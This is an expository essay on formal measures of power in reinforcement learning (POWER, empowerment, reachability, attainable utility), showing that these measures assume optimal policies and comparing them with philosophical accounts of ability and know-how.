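# Measuring power by what an agent could do at best or by what it can actually do

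## What formal measures of power compute

A formal measure of power is a number for how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, calculated without knowing what those goals are. Researchers in artificial intelligence use these measures to predict whether a system with unknown goals would try to gain control over its surroundings, and to discourage machines from doing irreversible damage. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) points out that money helps with many goals and that physical restraint hinders most of them. It adopts a definition of power from philosophy, the ability to achieve a range of goals.

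Most of the tools for turning that definition into a number come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system uses rewards to learn how to act.

### A robot with six states

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state after taking a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The model also includes a reward function and a discount rate.

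A slightly trimmed version of Turner and colleagues' running example is small enough to work by hand. A robot starts in a hallway (Hall), where it can switch off for good (Off), enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right. Once in a room, it cannot leave. Each room has two spots. The left door opens onto Left 1, with Left 2 beyond it, and the right door opens onto Right 1, with Right 2 beyond it. In the right-hand room, the robot can always stay where it is or cross to the other spot. The left-hand room is the same, except that a robot on Left 2 has to return to Left 1 on its next move. Every transition probability is 0 or 1. If the floor were slippery and crossing failed one time in ten, some of them would be 0.9 or 0.1 instead.

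The reward function represents the goal. It assigns a number to each state, and the robot collects that number at every step it spends there. The discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now.

A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state, and the value function gives the expected total discounted reward from a state under a given policy. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 for each step spent in Right 2 and nothing elsewhere. From Hall, the policy "go right, cross, stay" reaches Right 2 after two steps, so its value is 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1. A robot that goes right and then crosses back and forth forever gets about 4.3. One that goes right and flips a fair coin at every step gets 4.05, and one that goes left gets nothing. No policy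 has a higher value for this goal than the first, so the first is an optimal policy and 8.1 is the optimal value of Hall.

### POWER

Optimal value measures how well a state serves one goal. Turner and colleagues average it over many goals by drawing reward functions R from a probability distribution D, finding the state's optimal value for each R, and taking the mean.

The raw average needs two corrections, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out in plain terms. It includes the reward of the state the agent already occupies, which the agent can no longer affect, so Turner and colleagues subtract that reward. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and a scaling factor of (1 − γ)/γ prevents this. The result is the measure they write in capitals:

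POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V∗(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here E is the average over reward functions R drawn from D, and V∗(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s under R, which is the largest value any policy achieves from s.

Suppose D gives every state an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. In Off, the robot collects the same reward r forever, so the optimal value is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the scaling factor gives r. The average of r is 1/2, so the POWER of Off, like that of any dead end, is 1/2 at every discount rate.

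In Right 1, the best plan is to settle on whichever of the two spots has the higher reward. By the same algebra, the POWER of Right 1 is the average of the larger of two random draws. Both draws fall below x with probability x², so this average is 2/3. If the robot could settle on any of n spots at its next step, its POWER would be n/(n + 1). The highest possible POWER in a six-state world is therefore 6/7, for a state from which the agent can reach every state in one step and remain in any of them.

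Left 1 falls in between. When Left 2 has the higher reward, the robot can be there only every other step. The POWER of Left 1 is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). For γ near 0 this is close to 2/3, since only the next step counts much and the robot has two choices for it. For γ near 1 it falls to 7/12, or about 0.58.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, a measure that does not depend on the agent's goals. Salge and colleagues compare the agent's actions to signals that travel through the environment to its own sensors, and describe empowerment as the largest amount of information these signals can carry there.

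The unit of account is mutual information. It equals the uncertainty about a later observation O, minus the uncertainty that remains once the action A is known, in bits. How large it is depends on how often the agent takes each action: an agent that always does the same thing transmits nothing. Empowerment uses the most favourable frequencies, a quantity that communication engineers call channel capacity:

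Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; O | s)

In this formula, p(a) is a probability distribution over actions, and I is the mutual information. The action can be a single move or a sequence of n moves, and O is the observation after the last move.

When every action has one certain outcome, knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the observation. The agent does best by spreading its choices evenly over the observations it can reach, and empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of those observations. If the robot can see which state it is in, its one-step empowerment is 0 bits in Off, 1 bit in both Left 1 and Right 1, and about 1.58 bits in Hall, where three outcomes are possible. POWER ranks Right 1 above Left 1, but empowerment rates them equally because each offers two distinguishable end points and the measure does not depend on whether the robot can stay at them.

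Empowerment uses information and not just a count of possible observations, because a count alone would miss the effect of noise. Suppose the wiring in Right 1 came loose, so that "stay" and "cross" each landed the robot on either spot with equal chance. Two observations would still be possible, but the choice of action would not affect which one occurred, so empowerment would be zero.

### Reachability and attainable utility

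Two more measures come from research on side effects, the unintended damage that a machine does on the way to its goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define how reachable a state y is from a state x:

Reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[ γ^N ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under the policy. Reachability is therefore 1 if the agent is already at y, lower the longer the trip, and 0 if no policy ever reaches y. At γ = 0.9, the reachability of Right 2 is 0.81 from Hall and 0 from Off. At γ = 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever reaching y under any policy.

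Attainable utility replaces the target state with an arbitrary reward function r:

AU(s; r) = max over policies of E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ]

The agent passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on, starting from s. This is the optimal value function again. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) calls it attainable utility and uses changes in it to define a penalty for side effects. Reachability is the special case in which r is 1 for one state and 0 for all others, provided the agent can receive that 1 at most once. POWER is attainable utility averaged over many reward functions, with the two corrections described above.

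### Where perfection enters

POWER, reachability and attainable utility all contain a maximum over every policy. In POWER the maximum is inside the average, so a goal is drawn first and the agent then follows the best policy for that goal. If Turner and colleagues had put the maximum outside, and picked the one policy that does best on average across all goals, Right 1 would score 1/2, because every spot is worth 1/2 on average under the uniform distribution. The right-hand room's whole advantage over being switched off, 2/3 against 1/2, comes from assuming that the robot fits its behaviour to its goal without error.

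The transition probabilities are a less obvious place to look. Their presence in a formula is not in itself an idealization. The value of a fixed policy also depends on the true probabilities, since the world moves by them whatever the agent believes. Perfection comes in when the maximum is calculated with them. Krakovna and colleagues give a step-by-step rule for computing reachability in which this is easy to see. For any x other than y,

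Reach(x; y) = γ × max over actions a of Σ p(z | x, a) Reach(z; y)

where the sum runs over all possible next states z. At each step the rule selects the action that is best given the exact odds p, as if the agent knew them. Real learners seldom do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that standard techniques can solve for the optimal policy when the model of the world is known and small enough to tabulate, but that the model is typically unknown. Nor does any of the formulas subtract anything for the time or computation that finding the best policy would take.

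Empowerment is a little different because its maximum is taken over distributions of actions, and the agent has no goal to pursue well or badly. Salge and colleagues explain that the formula assumes a controller that is free to act and not tied to any existing pattern of behaviour. They add that an empowerment-seeking agent would not act on the distribution that achieves the maximum. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes that distribution as a device for scoring the state, not a model of what anyone will do. So it would be unfair to read empowerment as a prediction of perfect behaviour. Still, if the calculation uses the true probabilities, a robot that doesn't know which of its levers does what gets the same number of bits as one that has used them for years.

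The same idealization appears outside MDPs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees, which are diagrams of choices and chance events that end in final outcomes. Each strategy for a tree produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. On the paper's simplest definition, one position gives at least as much power as another if every lottery available in the second is also available in the first. A lottery is available if any possible strategy produces it, and the agent always picks the one with the highest expected utility. A chance to learn something before choosing can make more lotteries available, because a strategy can then depend on what the agent learns, but the agent in the model always uses that information flawlessly.

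### The missing argument

POWER depends on a state, a discount rate, a distribution over goals, and the environment's states, actions and transition probabilities. The formula has no input for the agent. Changing any of the inputs can change the score. Locking the robot in place in Right 1 would lower that state's score from 2/3 to 1/2. Raising γ lowers the score of Left 1, and a distribution that rewarded only Off would give Off the highest score.

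Two robots are in Right 1. One has mapped the building and plans well. The other flips a coin at every step, whatever its goal. Both have a POWER of 2/3, since they are in the same state and have the same actions open to them. The coin-flipper scores 1/2 if it is measured by what it actually collects, averaged over the same goals and with the same two corrections. A robot that is off gets the same score.

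POWER partly reflects the agent's body, since a jammed wheel removes an action or changes where it leads. The formula does not account for the agent's skill, its knowledge of the building or its time to plan.

Turner and colleagues define POWER in terms of optimal policies because they wanted to know how highly intelligent agents would tend to behave, and they took optimal policies as a reasonable formal stand-in. They grant that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, but they expect their main conclusions to generalize, since the field is always trying to push learned policies toward optimality. Leaving the agent out of the definition also lets one compare two situations without first settling who will be in them. An appendix to their paper defines a version of POWER that uses the policies a particular agent would follow.

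Other researchers want measures of power to take account of how the agent actually behaves. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues contrast empowerment with a measure of human power that starts from a given model of how a person would pursue each goal, without assuming the person does so optimally. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish between the control an agent could have in principle, the control it believes it has, and what it can actually do, which they call "true empowerment". They write that true empowerment is what one would ideally want, but they have no operational definition of it and so calculate something else. Part of the difficulty is that an agent's behaviour reflects its preferences as well as its limits. In an example they borrow from Polani, a footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball anywhere but will only ever shoot, and it is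 not obvious that wanting to score makes the player less powerful.

Anyone defining a measure of power has to decide whether its score should depend only on the situation, measuring the best that any agent could do from there, or also on the agent in it.

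## Why the best possible policy can be out of reach

Turner and colleagues point out in an appendix that POWER sometimes gives strange results. A reader of their paper could follow a policy that buys the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. Alexander Turner, the paper's first author, returned to the example on AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, where he said that winning only requires getting a ticket with the right number, and there is a policy that does this.

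The example depends on when the draw takes place. If the balls fall at random after the sale, the transition probabilities give every ticket the same tiny chance, and the optimal policy has no better odds than anyone else's. POWER overstates the reader's power only if the winning number is already fixed when the reader chooses a ticket, because the optimal policy then picks the winning ticket even though the reader doesn't know which one it is.

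Turner, who writes on LessWrong as TurnTrout, gave a second example in a short talk in 2020, in which a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Turner argued that your average optimal value is probably still high, because human brains are not secure systems and some weird series of twitches would probably incapacitate anyone watching. The optimal policy for almost any goal would start with the twitches and then pursue the goal. That such twitches exist is a guess. One commenter cited epilepsy in support, and another found the idea plausible but would not call it probable. Your average optimal value would depend on whether the twitches exist, even though this makes no difference to what happens next.

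Turner thought the problem was that these policies are not "cognitively accessible". Ben Pace, an audience member, asked how to define which policies a person can find. Turner suggested limiting how much the agent has observed or stopping its search after a set time, but admitted to having no clean answer yet.

### Four shortfalls

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) restates the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which is that real agents have limited information, computation and time, so they settle for solutions that are good enough. A slightly different division of these limits is more useful for measuring power.

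The lottery player lacks a fact and cannot work it out by thinking. Someone facing the soldiers may instead lack a plan. If they choose one of 20 movements each second, there are about ten trillion possible ten-second routines. Even someone who could tell whether any given routine would work would not have time to check them all. An agent may also know how to do a calculation but be unable to finish it, such as finding the digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰. Finally, a person who has the whole routine written down may be too clumsy to perform it.

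Searching for a plan is itself a kind of calculation, so the two are not sharply distinct. One difference is that a lucky guess can end a search, because the agent can check that the plan works. If the agent guesses the digit of π correctly, it still doesn't know that the guess is right.

The soldiers example mixes all four shortfalls, which makes it hard to see which assumption is at fault. A simpler case keeps them apart.

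### A safe with 10,000 codes

A safe opens with a four-digit code, and the agent has one try. The owner picked the code at random, and it is 4719.

In a model whose transition probabilities contain the code, entering 4719 opens the safe with probability 1 and every other entry fails. The maximum over policies selects 4719, so the score is 1. It would have been 1 for any other code too. An agent that doesn't know the code has to choose one entry for all the safes it might be facing, and each entry opens one safe in 10,000. The two scores differ only in the order of two operations:

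Code known: average over codes k of [ max over entries c of P(open | c, k) ] = 1

Code hidden: max over entries c of [ average over codes k of P(open | c, k) ] = 1/10,000

The same swap lowered the POWER of Right 1 from 2/3 to 1/2. In that example the robot had to choose without regard to its goal, whereas here it doesn't know the code when it chooses.

Now the owner tapes a note to the door. It gives the code as the four consecutive decimal digits of π starting at position 10¹⁰⁰. This determines the code, so an agent that grasps every consequence of what it reads would open the safe with probability 1. The note therefore makes the best policy given the agent's information 10,000 times more likely to succeed. A real agent can understand the note without being able to work out the digits, so its chance is still about 1 in 10,000.

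An agent may also lack the time to find the best policy or the accuracy to carry it out. Suppose that the agent has a complete wiring diagram of a lock with a fault that one sequence of 30 key presses sets off. The agent can check any sequence against the diagram in a second, but there are 10³⁰ sequences, so checking them all would take 10³⁰ seconds. Or suppose that the agent knows the four-digit code but hits the wrong key one time in ten. It then enters the code correctly with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

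| What the agent lacks | Best policy for the true environment | Best policy given the agent's information | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code | 1 | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 |
| Time to find the sequence | 1 | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Time to compute the code | 1 | 1 | About 1/10,000 |
| A steady hand | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The last row assumes that the model treats each key press as an action that can go wrong. If it instead treats "enter 4719" as a single action, it omits the tremor, and the first two scores in that row rise to 1. An ordinary MDP can therefore represent clumsiness if it describes the agent's body in enough detail.

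### Modelling what the agent does not know

Researchers have two standard ways to move from the first column of scores to the second. One is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation after each action but does not see the state itself (Krale, Koops et al., 2025, *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*). The agent can sum up its whole history as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Its policy then maps beliefs to actions.

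The other approach treats the rules of the environment as uncertain. The agent starts with a probability distribution over possible MDPs and updates it with experience. A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected value under that distribution. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) notes that this policy may not be optimal for the true MDP. The two approaches are equivalent for the safe, because the code can be treated as either a hidden state or an unknown rule.

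Bayes-optimal policies also account for learning. With n tries at the original safe, such a policy never repeats a code and succeeds with probability n/10,000. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that has to find a goal in a grid over several episodes of 15 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible squares systematically, and from the second episode it performs as well as an agent that knew the location from the start. An agent using posterior sampling, a common shortcut, picks one possible location at random, goes straight there, and picks again if the goal isn't there. It revisits squares and takes six episodes to perform as well.

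People use the shortcut because the Bayes-optimal policy is hard to find. Zintgraf and colleagues say that computing it is intractable for all but the smallest tasks. Updating the belief is often infeasible, and even when it is feasible, planning over all the beliefs the agent might come to hold usually isn't. Krale and colleagues note that finding an optimal policy for POMDPs is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can do it in every case. A measure based on Bayes-optimal policies gives the lottery player a sensible score, but it assumes an agent that does more computation than before.

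### Knowing everything that follows

The agent that opens the π safe is logically omniscient, which means that if it knows something, it also knows all the consequences, including every logical truth. This definition comes from *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026), which credits the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka with identifying the problem in 1962. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) reports Robert Stalnaker's objection that a logically omniscient person would never think over facts they already had, even though such thinking is most of what philosophers do.

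Bayesian models normally build this assumption in. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that knows the true physics of its universe and the starting conditions, but can work out what follows only very roughly. The paper calls this logical uncertainty, and ordinary Bayesian probability cannot represent it. An extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward across all of them. AIXI handles uncertainty about its environment very thoroughly, but as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, its definition ignores the agent's computation, and an environment with a short description can still take a great deal of computation to predict.

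*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a bet that pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and a certain payment of 0.6. Bayesian decision theory can only recommend calculating the digit. If no feasible method predicts the digit better than a coin flip, the sensible choice is the 0.6. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 1967) begins with an earlier version of this objection, from the statistician Leonard Savage, that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

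Oesterheld and colleagues propose a replacement criterion for agents that face a long series of decisions. The agent keeps testing every efficiently computable decision rule and follows those whose predicted rewards come true. If it is repeatedly offered a choice between a certain reward and a bet on a new digit of π, it learns to take the bet when the certain reward is below 1/2 and to refuse the bet when the certain reward is above 1/2. It learns this only in the long run, and the theory allows it to bet foolishly at the start. Oesterheld and colleagues also argue that no theory could prescribe the best use of, say, ten hours of computing time on any given problem. So their criterion does not score a single attempt to open a safe.

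Modelling uncertainty corrects for facts the agent doesn't know, but not for searches or calculations it can't finish.

### Reasons to keep the idealization

An optimal-policy measure is an upper bound on what an agent can actually do. If the best policy can't get the agent out of a room, nothing the agent learns or computes will. The bound also holds for agents that handle uncertainty perfectly. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) gives the value of the fully visible MDP as an upper bound on the value of the POMDP, and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) makes the same point about agents that don't know the rules. The bound assumes that the model lists everything the agent can do. If the model of a safe includes only key presses, an agent with a drill can exceed the bound.

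Whether an action seeks power depends on which of two states scores higher, and upper bounds can rank them in the wrong order. Krale and colleagues give a small example. An agent is in one of two equally likely states and earns 1 for guessing which. It can also wait, which reveals nothing and switches the state one time in five. The best it can do is guess at once, for an expected reward of 0.5. A common approximation assumes that the agent will see the state after its next action. At a discount rate of 0.95, this gives waiting a value of 0.95 and guessing a value of 0.5, although the true value of waiting is at most 0.475. POWER can fail in the same way, as Turner and colleagues show with an environment that has a vast number of actions.

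Several agents also can't always reach their upper bounds together. On AXRP, Turner described two bad chess players, each of whom could be sure to win by playing perfectly against the other's actual moves, though they can't both win the same game. Turner and Jacob Stavrianos had preliminary results showing that when players' payoffs always add up to the same constant, their total power is at least that constant, and equals it only when no player could do better by changing strategy alone. As the players improve, their total power falls. Filan found it odd that everyone is powerful as long as everyone is bad at the game. This is odd if power means what the players can actually do, but much less so if it means how much room there is to exploit the opponent.

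People who design for safety often want an upper bound anyway. Krale and colleagues mention medical treatment and flight paths, where it matters to know that no policy could do better than the one in use. Similarly, an engineer building a cell for an unknown prisoner would rather overestimate the prisoner's abilities than underestimate them. An upper bound works for designing walls but not locks, because a lock protects its contents only through what the intruder doesn't know or can't compute. An optimal-policy measure gives the intruder a score of 1 whether the safe has ten possible codes or 10⁴⁰, so it can't help anyone choose between the two. A useful worst case for a lock is the best intruder with a stated amount of information and computing power.

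Optimal-policy measures also need no model of the agent, which helps when the agent doesn't exist yet. But they can't rank two agents in the same situation, such as the planner and the coin-flipper in Right 1. *General agents contain world models* (2025) falls between the two approaches, describing an agent only by how competent it is compared with an optimal one. For goals up to a certain depth (roughly, the number of sub-goals), the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the optimal agent's, where δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. The result therefore depends on which optimal policy is used for comparison. At the original safe, an agent that enters a random code has a failure rate of 0.9999 compared with an agent that knows the code, and of 0 compared with the best policy available to anyone who doesn't.

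The remaining defence is that training pushes systems toward optimality, and for some systems this is provably true. *Reward is not the optimization target* mentions convergence theorems, which give the conditions that guarantee a learning algorithm will reach an optimal policy. It cites value iteration, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every state. That method could easily handle the robot with six states. But Turner and Tadepalli write in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward.

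Even successful training finds only the best policy given the information the system will have when it acts, which may be far from the best policy for the true environment. A system that practises on thousands of safes with the same code will soon open every one. If each safe has a new random code, its success rate will stay at 1 in 10,000 however long it trains.

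## What philosophers mean by ability and know-how

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, but this definition doesn't specify what an ability is. Philosophers usually study ability through the word "can", as in "I can swim across that river". One long-standing view is that people can do whatever is possible in their circumstances. This is close to an optimal-policy measure, and it has well-known counterexamples. Rival views require more than possibility, and look instead at what would happen if the person tried, or how often they would succeed.

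### What would happen if the agent tried

The best-known rival is the conditional analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) finds it strongly suggested in the work of David Hume and states it as follows:

S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

Defining ability as what an agent would do if it tried gets simple cases right. Most people would stand up if they tried, but would not lift a car. The definition also makes ability depend on how the agent responds to its own goal, which POWER leaves out. A novice and a grandmaster in the same chess position have the same legal moves, but perhaps only the grandmaster would win if they tried.

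In 1968 Keith Lehrer objected with the case of someone who has a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If this person chose to take one from a bowl, they would succeed, but they cannot bring themselves to choose to. Lehrer concluded that the person is unable to take one, even though the conditional is true.

One reply is to separate psychological from non-psychological ability and use the conditional only for the non-psychological kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the ordinary notion of ability seems to cover both. Donald Davidson attributed the problem to the word "try" and proposed that someone can do a thing intentionally if they would do it given desires and beliefs that make it rational. That does not help with Lehrer's case, because the person in it cannot have the required desire for a red sweet.

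Other philosophers blame conditionals in general. A crystal glass stuffed with packaging is still fragile, although it would not break if struck. If conditionals cannot define fragility, their failure to define ability may be no surprise. Michael Fara therefore defines ability as a disposition to do something when one tries to. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue that such accounts share some of the conditional analysis's problems.

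In *Agentive Modals* (2016), Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan grant for the sake of argument that someone with such a phobia would take the sweet if they tried, though they are not fully convinced.

Lehrer's case raises the question of whether an agent's motives should count among its limits when we measure power. POWER is calculated for an agent that pursues whatever goal is drawn from a distribution, so the person with the aversion would count as able to take the sweet. That is reasonable for finding out what the same body could do with different motives, but it is a poor guide to what this person could bring themselves to do.

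The conditional analysis also fails in the other direction, because someone can have an ability even if it is false that they would succeed if they tried. A good golfer who misses an easy putt was presumably able to make it, but she tried and failed, so it is false that she would have made it if she had tried. Similarly, most people can breathe normally but would not if they tried to, because they would start concentrating on their breath.

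### Skill without an opportunity

Defenders of the conditional analysis can answer the golf case by distinguishing general from specific abilities. A trained pianist with no piano has the general ability to play but not the specific ability to play now, because a specific ability requires everything needed for the performance to be in place. The golfer had the general ability to sink putts like that one, but perhaps lacked the specific ability to sink that particular putt.

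For goals that involve playing the piano, the situation of a pianist without a piano has low POWER if no policy leads to one. A novice's situation at a concert grand has high POWER, because some sequence of key presses would produce a flawless sonata. POWER therefore measures the opportunity that a specific ability requires beyond a general one, but not the skill that both require.

Philosophers disagree about whether general or specific abilities are more basic. Some hold that a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity. Others hold that a general ability consists in having specific abilities across a suitable range of circumstances. On the second view, one could calculate a general ability by scoring the same agent in many situations and combining the results, though someone would still have to choose the situations. A pianist who plays well only on a familiar instrument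 in an empty room has a narrow general ability.

### Why Kenny denied that ability is possibility

The view closest to an optimal-policy measure treats ability as a restricted kind of possibility. On this view, a person can do A if they do A in at least one possible world (a complete way things might have gone) that meets some condition, such as keeping the person's body and surroundings fixed. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern 2024) illustrates this with a bird called Flo. Flo can fly if she is a swallow with nothing in her way, because she flies in some world that meets the condition, but she can't if she is a penguin, because she doesn't fly in any world where she has the same body.

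Anthony Kenny argued in the 1970s that ability does not follow the logic of possibility. Whatever happens is possible, so if ability were possibility, doing something once would prove that one had the ability to do it. But a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Kenny himself guessed the order of the vowels in "seize" each time he spelled it. He was right about half the time, but he denied that his correct guesses showed that he could spell the word.

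A defender can reply that ability follows a weaker logic of possibility, without the rule that whatever happens is possible. Kenny's other argument blocks this reply. Someone with a pack of cards face down can draw a card that is either red or black on request, but they can't draw a red one on request, or a black one on request. Yet even the weakest standard logic of possibility contains the rule that if "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is possible. The rule holds because in any world where the person draws a red or black card, the card has one particular colour.

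Mark Brown avoided this by replacing single worlds with sets of worlds. On his account, a person can do A if there is an accessible set of worlds and they do A in every world in that set. If the card is red in some worlds in a set and black in the others, the set shows that the person can draw a red or black card, but not that they can draw a red one or that they can draw a black one, which is the result Kenny wanted. Formal logics of strategy use a similar structure.

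Whether an optimal-policy measure makes the mistake Kenny identified depends on what its model contains. Suppose Alice has a shuffled pack laid out face down, and turning over each card is a separate action. If the transition probabilities contain the order of the pack, some action gives a red card with probability 1 and another gives a black card with probability 1. The best policy for each colour always succeeds, so Alice scores as if she could draw either colour on request. This measure makes the mistake because its model treats the order as known. If the model leaves the order to chance, the best policy for drawing red succeeds with probability 1/2, the best policy for drawing black also succeeds with probability 1/2, and the best policy for drawing either colour succeeds with probability 1. These numbers fit Kenny's verdict, even though they come from a maximum over policies.

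The same assumption affects the other measures. If the two colours have independent random rewards, like the two spots in the robot's right-hand room, Alice averages 2/3 when the order is known and 1/2 when it isn't. If she observes only the colour, her empowerment is 1 bit when the calculation uses the order and 0 bits when it doesn't.

The hopeless darts player's score depends on how finely the model describes a throw. If "throw at the bullseye" is a single action that succeeds once in a thousand tries, the player scores 0.001, which is fair. If the model instead lists every precise arm movement, each with one certain result, then some movement hits the bullseye and the player scores 1.

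### Which actions count as available

Mandelkern and colleagues try to repair the conditional analysis by allowing the agent to achieve one thing by trying another:

An agent S can do an action A if and only if there is some practically available action B such that S would do A if S tried to do B.

This explains why people can breathe normally, since they will do so if they try to do something else, such as work on a paper. It also answers Lehrer. If taking a red sweet is not practically available to someone with the phobia, they cannot take one, whatever would happen if they tried.

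An example from Timothy Williamson shows why the phrase "practically available" matters. Lizzie has one try at a grid of 100 buttons, exactly one of which wins a prize, and she doesn't know which one. If each button press counted as available, Lizzie could win the prize, because one of those presses would win it. But if the buttons were on the console of a falling plane, one of them turned on the autopilot, and the crew asked whether anyone could turn it on, they would be right to blame Lizzie for calling out "I can!"

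Mandelkern and colleagues therefore add a condition about knowledge. An action normally counts as available only if the agent could reasonably choose it to achieve the goal, which requires knowing that it is a way to do so. Lizzie doesn't know that pressing button seven is a way to win, so that action doesn't count as available to her when the goal is winning. The condition still allows that she can press button seven, since she knows how to do that.

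A bystander who knows the answer might nevertheless say, "Lizzie can win; she just has to push the seventh button." Mandelkern and colleagues take this as a second, objective reading of "can", on which an agent's options are assessed in light of all the relevant facts. Skill still matters on this reading. Suppose Smith, an expert, and Susie, a small child, are both throwing darts that are heavier than usual, and neither knows it. It sounds true that Smith can hit the bullseye and just has to compensate for the weight, but this doesn't sound clearly true of Susie, because knowing about the weight wouldn't help her.

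Like the objective reading, an optimal-policy measure treats the agent as having facts it lacks. If the measure's actions are fine-grained enough, it also treats the agent as having skills it lacks. A measure based on the subjective reading would instead have to record which plans the agent knows about and check that the agent could carry them out. For example, someone who knows that a safe's code is a string of digits far along in π knows a way to open it, but would still fail if they tried.

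Mandelkern later discussed a further difficulty, raised by an anonymous reviewer, about how to divide the available actions into options. Suppose that one of ten buttons turns on the autopilot, and Jim doesn't know which. If "press a button" is the only option, the account gives a 1/10 chance that he can turn it on. If pressing each button is a separate option, the chance is 1, because one of the options is certain to work. But a context could also group the options into pressing button 1 or 2, button 3 or 4, and so on, which gives 1/2, or into pressing an odd or an even button, which gives 1/5. Nobody seems to use "can" in a way that fits these intermediate numbers.

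Still, each intermediate number is the chance that Jim would succeed if someone told him which of the listed options to take. If he learned which pair contained the right button, he would succeed half the time, and if he learned only whether its number was odd or even, he would succeed one time in five. The same holds for another puzzle Mandelkern discusses, in which Ann may draw one card from either of two packs without looking. With two options, one for each pack, the account gives a chance of 7/16 that she can draw a club, although the natural answers are 1/4 and 1. She would have that chance if someone told her which pack, if either, would give her a club. So with a fine-grained list of options, the account can assume information the agent doesn't have, even when the agent can take every option on the list.

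Calculating a measure also requires a list of available actions, and Mandelkern and colleagues give no rule for writing one. They accept that what is reasonable for a person to choose may depend partly on what the person is able to do, and say they aim to clarify the word "can", not to define ability in other terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Lehrer's example to argue that the account does not explain why taking a sweet is available to most people but not to the person with the aversion.

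### Whether one success proves an ability

Two of the three co-authors later took opposite sides on Kenny's darts player. In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan considers a player who always hits the board but often hits the bottom half when aiming for the top, and the top half when aiming for the bottom. The player knows that the next dart will hit one of the halves. If success proved ability, it would follow that the player can hit the top or can hit the bottom. If the board were divided into a million numbered regions, the same reasoning would imply that there is a particular region the player can hit, which is very hard to believe.

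But Boylan also notes that once a beginner has hit the bullseye, it is hard to deny that they were able to hit it on that throw. It sounds equally absurd to say "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will." Boylan proposes that the future is open in a way that the past is not. Before the throw, "I can hit the bullseye" is true if some available action settles that the dart will land there, false if every available action settles that it won't, and otherwise neither true nor false. After a lucky hit, the outcome is settled, so "I was able to hit it" is true.

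This also changes the treatment of Kenny's cards. The joint paper's reply was that neither "he can draw red" nor "he can draw black" is definitely true before the draw. Boylan objects that this reply works only if the person doesn't try any available action. If they do try one, the outcome that matters on the joint account is what really happens, so they already count as able to draw whichever colour they are about to draw.

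Mandelkern concludes instead that success does entail ability and that ability doesn't require control. The evidence comes from judgments about chance. Suppose Susie hits the bullseye once in every thousand throws. People say there is a 0.1% chance that she can hit it on her next throw. If ability required control, they should say zero, because everyone knows she has none. People also aren't simply reporting the chance that she will hit it, because the two chances can differ. Suppose Ginger makes 10% of her free throws and there is a 20% chance that her coach will send her on to take one. The chance that she can score is still 10%, even though the chance that she will is only 2%.

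These judgments are Mandelkern's own, supported by informal polling and by speakers of Hindi and French, so they are not strong evidence about how people in general talk. They do suggest that a measure could use the probability of success given that the agent tries. Boylan's account is stricter about ability before the event, since it requires an action that guarantees the outcome. A measure built on it would not count a 99% chance of success as an ability unless the remaining 1% depended on facts that the context allows one to ignore.

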